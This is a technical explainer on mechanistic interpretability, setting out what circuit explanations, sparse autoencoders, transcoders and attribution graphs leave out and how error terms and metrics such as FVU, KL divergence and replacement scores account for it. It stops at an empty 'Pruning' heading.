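# What Interpretability Explanations Leave Out, Layer by Layer, and How to Account for It

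## What is left out when a network's computation is explained?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computation. Most of this work concerns language models, which take in a text and assign a probability to every possible next word. Choosing one word can take billions of multiplications. An explanation that a person can read has to be far smaller, so the researcher replaces some of the computation with something simpler, deletes some, holds some fixed and treats some as irrelevant. All of this is the discarded part of the explanation.

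*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, puts incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis: a researcher can identify a real pathway from input to output and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. This does little harm when someone is fixing a single bug and needs to know only enough to fix it. It matters more when someone wants to verify that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since the capability could depend on what the explanation leaves out.

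### A transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If $a_k$ and $m_k$ stand for the outputs of the attention part and the MLP at layer $k$, and $h_0$ for the token's starting vector,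 the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

Explaining the computation is harder than the formula makes it look, because the terms of the sum depend on one another. Layer $k$ computes $a_k$ and $m_k$ from the stream it receives, so a change to an early term changes the later ones too. This makes it hard for a researcher to isolate what each term contributed, or to remove one term and keep the rest. Information that one layer adds also stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues note.

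Two details of the architecture matter for explanations. First, an attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head's computation has two parts. One part produces the attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position contributes, and the other determines what information the head carries over from those positions. Second, a normalisation step rescales the stream before each part of a layer by dividing it by a measure of its size.

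### Features, transcoders and circuits

Single neurons inside a model tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers look for better units. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that takes an activation $h$ (any vector inside the model, often the residual stream at one layer) and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features. An encoder computes the weights $z$, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions into a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. In the standard form, training minimises

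$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises large or numerous weights, and $\lambda$ controls how much the second counts relative to the first. Reducing the second penalty therefore introduces some inaccuracy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses SAEs for Google's model Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, the SAE has about 16,000 features for a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, and roughly a hundred features are active on a typical token.

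The error term, $e = h - \hat{h}$, is the part of the activation $h$ that the active features miss. Adding $e$ back to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ gives $h$ exactly, so inserting the SAE and keeping the error term leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

An SAE describes a vector at one place in the network. A transcoder instead approximates a step of the computation, predicting an MLP's output from its input, again through a small number of active features. The transcoder's error term is the true output minus the predicted one. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature also contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of later layers. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model, a copy of the original network with some parts swapped for interpretable ones.

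A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The components may be whole attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE features.

### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation during a run and looking at the output. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation with its value on another input. If a component has the value 5 on the prompt under study, an average of 3 over a dataset, and the value 1 on another prompt, the three methods replace the 5 with 0, 3 and 1 respectively.

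A component can be deleted by setting its output to zero, but as Li and Subramani remark, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. If the output always sits near 3, the later layers were trained with a value near 3. Replacing the output with a mean or a resampled value keeps it closer to what the network normally produces. However, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and leave in place whatever is constant. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a model is completing "the capital of France is", and a researcher overwrites some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations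 matter for the difference between the two countries. The test does not show how the model determines that the answer should be a city, because both sentences call for a city.

The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it. The difficulty of the test depends on which values replace the ablated components' outputs. Mean ablation requires the circuit to work with only one typical value from each component, while resampling requires it to work with every value those components might supply. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) therefore describes mean ablation as the strictly weaker requirement.

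### Four measures

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) applies to activations. It compares the squared reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{h}$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

If the average squared error is 20 and the average squared distance from the mean is 100, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.2. A reconstruction that always returned the mean would have an FVU of 1. FVU weights every direction of the vector equally, although later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others.

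The other measures apply to the output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the next token, $P$ from the original model and $Q$ from the altered one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With only two possible tokens, the divergence between $P = (0.8,\ 0.2)$ and $Q = (0.5,\ 0.5)$ is about 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

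The cross-entropy increase takes the actual text as its reference. Cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token $y$ that really comes next, and it is the loss that language models minimise in pretraining. The increase is the altered model's loss minus the original's:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}[-\log Q(y)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log P(y)].$$

If the probability of the right token falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss on that token rises by about 0.22 nats. When the loss is averaged over tokens, increases on some can cancel decreases on others. If an altered model does worse on half the tokens and better by the same amount on the other half, its average loss doesn't change, even though its KL divergence from the original is positive on every token.

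Finally, the recovered fraction places an explanation on a scale that runs from a baseline to the full model:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{explanation}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The score $S$ can be a loss or any other measure of performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this ratio to score circuits, with the fully ablated model as the baseline, and Barez and colleagues give the same ratio for the loss of a model that runs on reconstructed activations. Suppose the full model's loss is 3.0 nats, the loss with reconstructions is 3.7 and the baseline loss is 10.0. Then $R = (3.7 - 10.0)/(3.0 - 10.0) = 0.9$. The missing tenth is 0.7 nats, and a different baseline would make the same 0.7 nats a different fraction. $R$ can also fall below 0 or above 1, because an altered model can do worse than the baseline or beat the original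 on the chosen score.

### Five kinds of omission

Reconstruction error is the easiest omission to see. For any input, a researcher can compute the error $e$, measure its length, and remove it from the run to see how the output changes. But $e$ has no interpretation. It appears in a graph of the computation as an error node, and Sharkey and colleagues object that such nodes are a poor solution because they hold everything the features failed to capture.

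Omitted components and connections also leave a remainder, but measuring it requires going back to the network and ablating them. The result depends on the ablation method. Zero ablation removes everything the omitted components contributed, while mean ablation leaves the constant part of their contribution in place, so that part isn't counted. Inactive features are even harder to detect, because a list of active features omits them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) map the features that are active on a single prompt, and they warn that the answer may depend on a feature being inactive because other features have suppressed it.

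An explanation leaves out any computation that is held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, because this makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear and easy to add up. With the error terms added back, every activation and the output match the original exactly, and all four measures are perfect. But the explanation doesn't cover how the model arrived at those attention patterns. In one of their examples, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". With attention frozen, the explanation is that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It omits the interesting step, which is how the model located "Sally" by way of the "Aunt" in front of it. This omission can't be detected on the original prompt, only when someone changes the prompt or an activation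 and the frozen values no longer fit.

An explanation may also treat some variation as irrelevant. Suppose a researcher proposes that an attention head detects whether the previous word is a name. Which name it is should then make no difference, and the researcher can test this by swapping in the head's activation from a text with a different name. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing such hypotheses, uses swaps of this kind. If the output gets worse, the size of the change measures some of what the explanation left out. The swap can't reveal the effect of anything the two texts have in common, and averaging over many swaps can hide errors that go in opposite directions.

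A feature's label can also misdescribe what the feature does. Researchers, or language models working for them, often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what those texts share. Ameisen and colleagues describe how this misled them over arithmetic. They judged one feature by the text that followed its activations and thought it represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The four measures don't use labels, so a wrong label doesn't affect them. Finding the mistake takes a separate test, described by Sharkey and colleagues, in which a person or an AI system uses only the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new inputs, then compares the predictions with the real activations.

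Even when an explanation leaves a remainder that can be measured, its size in the activations is a poor guide to its importance. Later layers may hardly use the directions in which a large error vector points, and a small error can still change which of two words the model outputs. So the first thing to establish about any discarded part is how much it affects the output.

Researchers can check an SAE or a transcoder at its own layer while leaving the rest of the model intact. But an explanation of a whole model, with dozens of layers, relies on all the replacements at once. Each replacement's error enters the residual stream and affects the computation at every later layer, where other replacements add errors of their own. Some of these errors may cancel and others may grow in later layers, so many local errors, each small enough to ignore, could add up to a large one in the output.

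## What is in the error term of a sparse autoencoder?

With the error term included, an SAE's description of an activation always adds up:

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e.$$

Here $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the weight and direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant vector. An SAE that returned zero for every input would also satisfy the equation, with $e = h$, so satisfying it is no evidence that the SAE is good. More useful questions are how much of the model's behaviour depends on $e$ and what $e$ consists of.

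### Error nodes in a feature circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the error term part of the circuit in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. The errors of these SAEs account for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Each feature at each token position is a node in the circuit graph, and so is each error vector. An error node is much coarser than a feature node because it holds a vector of 512 numbers and has no label.

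To decide which nodes belong in the circuit, Marks and colleagues use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score $m$, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in $m$ when its value $a$ from the first sentence gives way to its value $a'$ from the second. Running the model again for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient of $m$:

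$$m(a') - m(a) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a).$$

For more accuracy, they use gradients from ten points between $a$ and $a'$. Every node whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold stays in the circuit, whether it is a feature or an error node.

They then tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement by mean-ablating everything outside the circuit and computing the recovered fraction. They left the first two layers intact, because components there tend to handle specific words, and the test sentences used different words. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of plain neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because a single error node can carry as much information as a whole layer's output. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream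 error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing the error nodes of the MLPs and attention layers did less damage.

The difference may arise because the residual stream is a running sum. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything the earlier layers have written, so dropping its error affects all of their contributions, while dropping an MLP SAE's error affects only that MLP's contribution.

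Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replicated the result in *RelP*, choosing the nodes differently. They replaced the gradient with coefficients from a method that passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules. Residual-stream errors again mattered most. But they used the same model and SAEs, so the replication mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on how the nodes are chosen.

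In another test, Marks and colleagues showed that the errors are not enough by themselves. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes, while leaving the rest of the model running, eliminated the model's performance even when every error term stayed in place. So in this small model, choosing the right verb depends on both the features and the errors.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts an early experiment on GPT-2 small that tested whether SAE errors do more harm than random changes of the same size. The experiment replaced a residual-stream activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random vector at exactly the same distance from the original. The reconstruction did more damage at every layer, raising KL divergence and loss by roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much. Reconstructions tend to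 be slightly too short, but this did not explain the gap, which remained even when the replacement affected only one token. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was much smaller, at 0.9 to 1.7. The residual-stream result seemed to suggest that SAEs were systematically losing what the model needed most.

The comparison depended on the choice of random vector. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a vector drawn evenly from all directions points mostly along directions in which they barely vary. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in follow-up work that moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) did one of these follow-ups, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They pushed activations progressively further along the direction of the SAE's error, and the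 KL divergence stayed almost flat at first, then rose roughly linearly. For ordinary SAEs, the curve was close to that of their improved random baseline.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a similar result using a different method. They moved an activation towards a target in small steps and recorded the step at which the model's output changed fastest. This was step 41 on average when the target was a real activation, about step 41 when it was the SAE's reconstruction of that activation, and about step 52 when it was random. The model therefore responds to reconstructions much as it does to real activations, though slightly less.

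The errors of these SAEs seem to be about as harmful as a step of the same length from one real activation towards another. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a step changes information that the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim also looked at end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs' errors are long but change the output little. The KL divergence stays low until a perturbation in the error's direction reaches a length of about 50, then rises sharply.

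### The predictable half

Engels and colleagues measured how well a linear function of the activation $h$ can predict the SAE's error. They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. A linear function can only weight and add the numbers in $h$, whereas an SAE can also switch features on and off.

They first predicted the squared length of the error. Across models, layers and SAEs, the prediction accounted for between 70% and 95% of its variance. The error vector itself is harder to predict. The share of its variance that the best linear map accounted for ranged from 15% to 72%, and Engels and colleagues summarise it as about half. If $B$ is that map, the error splits into two parts:

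$$e = \underbrace{Bh}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bh)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

The map $B$ does more than correct the length of the Gemma Scope reconstructions, which are about 10% too short. If it only corrected length, $Bh$ would point in the same direction as $h$, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

Features that the SAE has missed should end up in the linear part of the error. Suppose, for example, that an activation is the sum of a hundred features in nearly perpendicular directions, and the SAE reconstructs sixty of them perfectly. The error is then the sum of the other forty, and a linear map can recover it quite well from the activation by keeping the forty missing directions and discarding the rest.

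The nonlinear part has a different source. Since $e = h - \hat{h}$, and $h$ is trivially a linear function of itself, anything in $e$ that a linear map of $h$ can't predict must come from $\hat{h}$. If $Ah$ is the best linear prediction of the reconstruction, then $Bh = h - Ah$, and

$$e - Bh = Ah - \hat{h}.$$

The nonlinear error is the nonlinear part of the SAE's output with the sign reversed, so in this sense the SAE introduces it. A better SAE still might not avoid it, because the activations may contain something that no short sum of fixed directions fits well.

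The linear and nonlinear parts of the error behave differently as SAEs grow. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with increasing numbers of features while holding the number of active features per token fixed. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the total error shrank, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. In an invented example, a small SAE has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.30, half of it nonlinear, and a larger one has an FVU of 0.20, three quarters of it nonlinear. The nonlinear error is 0.15 in both, so all the improvement comes from the linear part, as one would expect if that part consists largely of features the smaller SAE had no room for. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with size, though there were fewer SAEs to compare.

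Larger SAEs also mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. The size of a small SAE's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicts the size of a large SAE's error on that token well.

If these trends continue, scaling SAEs will not eliminate their error. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in very wide SAEs. That is an extrapolation, and the nonlinear error is only assumed to stay constant beyond the sizes they measured.

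They ran three further tests to see whether the split is meaningful:

- They predicted the squared length of each part from $h$, which should work well for a sum of nearly perpendicular features. It worked less well for the nonlinear part.
- They trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part ended with an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability.
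- They added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the model. Each part repaired the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

The differences in the second test are small. The third test is hard to interpret for the nonlinear part, because $\hat{h} + (e - Bh) = Ah$, so restoring the nonlinear error replaces the reconstruction with a linear function of the true activation. If the loss improves, we can't tell from this test whether the error held something the model uses or the model simply no longer receives the SAE's distortions.

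Engels and colleagues also tried to shrink the nonlinear error. A stronger encoder, which searches the same dictionary of features for a better combination on each input, lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So most of the nonlinear error does not come from a poor choice among the available features. SAE outputs from the components just before the layer did a little better, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

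Later work supports the view that the linear part of the error consists of features the SAE hasn't learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text, also for Gemma 2 9B. It reports that on clinical text the specialised SAEs leave a smaller error, and a larger share of it is nonlinear. An SAE that doesn't have to cover all of language can use its features for the patterns of one field, so those patterns no longer appear in the linear error.

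The origin of the floor is less clear. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposal, that activations contain a dense, unstructured component alongside the sparse features. Even a perfectly trained SAE would leave part of this component in its error, because its code is sparse. The evidence is a control experiment in which researchers trained SAEs on random Gaussian data. Doubling the SAE's width cuts the error by about 3% on this data (a scaling exponent of about −0.04), compared with about 16% on activations from GPT-2 small (an exponent of −0.26). Since widening an SAE barely reduces its error on unstructured data, a component of this kind would look like a floor. The survey also warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, some of which measure influence on the output instead of missing variance.

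Results for image classifiers are somewhat different. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tries to predict a classifier's mistakes from the part of an activation that a reconstruction leaves out. The SAE leaves 26% of the variance unexplained, slightly less than a reconstruction from principal components (the directions along which the data vary most), but its errors predict the classifier's mistakes less well. The paper suggests that this is because an SAE uses a different set of features for each image, so its errors on two images of the same class don't lie in a common set of directions and mostly reflect details specific to each image.

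### Restoring what the errors compute

A follow-up to Marks and colleagues' work tried to find out what some error nodes do in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. It gave the model sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". As in Pythia-70M, removing the residual-stream errors hurt far more than removing those of the MLPs and attention layers. The most influential error nodes were at the last word, "hate". They formed a chain from one layer's error to the next, leading to features at about layer 18, including one for a plural subject.

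The researchers hypothesised that the model builds this feature piece by piece over several layers. An SAE trained on a single layer would not capture the unfinished feature, so the pieces would end up in the error term. If so, ablating the errors should ruin the answer, and restoring the finished feature to its original value should repair it.

They mean-ablated the error nodes at the last word in all but the last two layers. On prompts where the model had clearly preferred the right verb, the recovered fraction fell to 0.13. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone was not enough, but restoring about 25 of the most influential features at layers 18 and 19 brought the fraction back to around 0.8. Much of the errors' effect on this task therefore passes through features that the SAEs find a few layers later.

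This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may seem. Failing to restore the answer would have refuted the hypothesis, but restoring it could have other explanations. The errors might contain ordinary features that the earlier SAEs missed, and these would feed the later features in the same way. The researchers found this explanation a little odd, because a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss features for something as common as verb agreement, but they couldn't rule it out.

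Another objection is that removing the error may disrupt the later layers even if the error held no information about the subject. A reconstruction without its error is a kind of vector that those layers never received in training, and this unfamiliar input alone could stop them from computing the plural-subject feature. Restoring the feature would repair the answer in that case too. The researchers replied that when they copied the error nodes from a sentence with the other grammatical number, the model shifted towards the other verb. An error that only kept the activation normal wouldn't have this effect. Both explanations could still be partly true. One proposed test is to repeat the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the objection would be stronger.

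### Small errors that do harm, large ones that don't

Work from 2026 shows more clearly how little the size of the error reveals about its importance. Part of the trouble is the FVU itself. In many language models a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions, known as massive activations. They stretch the data so much that most of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write the FVU as a weighted average,

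$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

where $w_1$ is the share of variance along that direction, $\text{FVU}_{1}$ is the error there, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the error in everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.89%. An SAE that gets this one direction right scores almost perfectly whatever it does elsewhere. Delisle and Tan's SAE for this model explains 99.96% of the variance and still leaves 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

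The size of the problem varies between SAEs. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two collections that Engels and colleagues used, the error outside the main direction is typically 2 to 5% higher than the reported error. For the newer Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice as high.

Delisle and Tan also measured how much the loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation at one middle layer. All the SAEs in this table use at most 64 active features per token.

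| Model | FVU | FVU outside the main direction | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
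| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

Gemma-2-9B has an FVU about 180 times that of Qwen-2.5-7B, yet its loss rises less. Even after correcting for the main direction, a larger error doesn't always come with a larger rise in loss. Pythia-70M has the smallest corrected error but the second-largest rise in loss. Some of this mismatch must come from differences between the models, which may depend to different degrees on the layer in question.

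Comparisons within one model avoid that problem. Delisle and Tan trained a second set of SAEs on activations from which they had subtracted the main direction, and added it back afterwards. This reduced both the error outside the main direction and the rise in loss, but not in proportion. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error fell by 34% and the rise in loss by 44%. In Pythia-6.9B, the error fell by only 1.9%, but the rise in loss fell by 10.6%.

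The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Suppose two SAEs each leave a squared error of 10, one in the direction that marks a noun as plural and the other in a direction that no later layer uses. Their FVU is the same, but only the first error will produce wrong verbs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that two reconstructions with equal squared error can preserve different linear readouts, which are simple predictors that extract a piece of information from an activation. It proposes adding a second training penalty when predictions from the reconstruction differ from predictions from the original.

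*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B, which removes differences between models and layers. It examines how well the separate effects of features predict the effect of changing several together. Across 1,800 measurements for each of three tasks, a lower FVU did not go with fewer mistakes about the direction of the combined effect (rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01). A measure based directly on the features' combined effects did better, but its correlations were still only moderate (0.27 to 0.43).

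A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, so the explained part of an activation can be wrong without the error term showing it. This is hard to check in a language model, where nobody knows the true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these three kinds found only three features. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9% of them, but only 43% when some features were more common than others.

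The same split between reconstruction and behaviour appears in transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked whether a transcoder does anything that the MLP's own neurons can't. They kept only the most active neurons for each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B this worked badly, with an FVU above 1. After they trained one linear map to correct the pruned output, the replacement model had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but its FVU was still substantially higher. Adding more correction terms lowered the FVU further without improving the KL divergence. They found the same pattern in other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

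Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained their linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, while standard transcoder training optimizes only for a close match to the MLP's output, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training target. The finding that FVU and KL divergence can rank two replacements in opposite orders still holds.

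Shabalin and Piotrowski have a second argument that doesn't depend on the linear map. Many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. At one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two responses. The neuron-like features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05. The other features help reconstruct the output but do little to reproduce how the MLP responds to changes in its input.

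They may still represent something. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. It did for 76% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such pairs as units or the transcoder added them.

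## How do attribution graphs count what they do not explain?

Replacing one MLP with a transcoder leaves one error vector at each token position. An attribution graph, which traces a predicted word back to the words of the prompt, needs transcoders at every layer, so even a short prompt leaves hundreds of error vectors. Each can affect everything the model computes after it. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed these graphs at the AI company Anthropic, summarize the errors in two scores between 0 and 1. The scores are useful, but they cover less of the discarded part than their names suggest.

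### From transcoder to graph

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to later layers as well as their own. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all the features up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the largest had 30 million features, about 235 of them active, and an error of 21.7%.

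The replacement model uses these predictions in place of all the MLPs, while attention runs as normal. Every feature reads a stream that earlier replacements have changed, although training used only the original model's activations. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts that the original model got right with a confidence below 80%, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easily predicted words.

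A model that disagrees with the original half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining it. Attribution graphs therefore use a local replacement model, built for each prompt by adding back the error terms and freezing attention and normalisation. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, this local model behaves like the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input.

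Because so much is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is just the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. These effects are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings (the vectors the prompt's tokens start with), the active features, the error vectors and the logits of the likely next tokens. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can't trace a path back any further than that node.

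### The two scores

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and then divide by the total entering each node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{v,u}$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from node $u$. Squaring the matrix gives the strength of all two-step paths, cubing it gives the three-step paths, and the sum is the influence matrix:

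$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series is finite because edges only run forwards through the network. The entry $B_{t,u}$ is the total influence of node $u$ on logit $t$ over paths of every length.

Every path traced back from the logit ends either at a token or at an error node, so the influence of the tokens and the influence of the errors sum to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' share:

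$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,u}.$$

The completeness score looks at single steps. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that does not come from error nodes. Then

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v},$$

where $v$ runs over the features and the logit. The weight $w_v$ is $B_{t,v}$ for a feature and 1 for the logit itself. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out both formulas in this form.

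In a graph with one feature, the logit might get 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error node, while the feature gets 70% from the tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is then $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, and the completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7)/(1 + 0.8) \approx 0.76$. Completeness is higher because it counts each step that features explain, even if an error node enters elsewhere on the same path.

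For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compare a cross-layer transcoder that has 10 million features with a set of per-layer transcoders that have 10 million in total.

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two methods explain almost the same share of each step, but their replacement scores are far apart because the shares multiply along paths of different lengths. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, the share left after 2.3 steps is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. For the per-layer transcoders, the share left after 3.7 steps is $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the replacement scores.

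This consistency check is only rough because it may combine figures from two different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues give the path lengths beside links to graphs for one prompt (an analogy about capital cities) and the scores beside links to graphs for another (a sentence about telephone interviews). They don't say whether the numbers are averages or describe those particular graphs.

The definitions also imply an exact relation that needs no second prompt. Imagine walking backwards from the logit, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its share. On average, a step lands on an error node with probability $1 - \text{Completeness}$, and the first such landing ends the walk. If $\bar{L}$ is the average number of steps in a walk, then

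$$1 - \text{Replacement} = (1 - \text{Completeness}) \times \bar{L}.$$

In the one-feature graph, $\bar{L}$ is 1.8, and $0.244 \times 1.8 = 0.44$, as the relation requires. The relation gives about 2.0 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 for the per-layer ones. These are shorter than the published lengths, which count only paths that start at a token, because an error can enter halfway up the network. If the cross-layer transcoder had the same short paths but the completeness of the per-layer ones, its replacement score would still be about 0.57. So most of its advantage in that score, roughly 0.20 out of 0.24, comes from having fewer steps at which an error can enter.

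Results on a deeper model also fit this. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. The best one reached a completeness of 0.90 but a replacement score of only 0.62, about the same as in the 18-layer model. The relation implies paths of about four steps. Even with nine tenths of each step explained, more than a third of the influence on the output begins in error nodes.

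### Pruning

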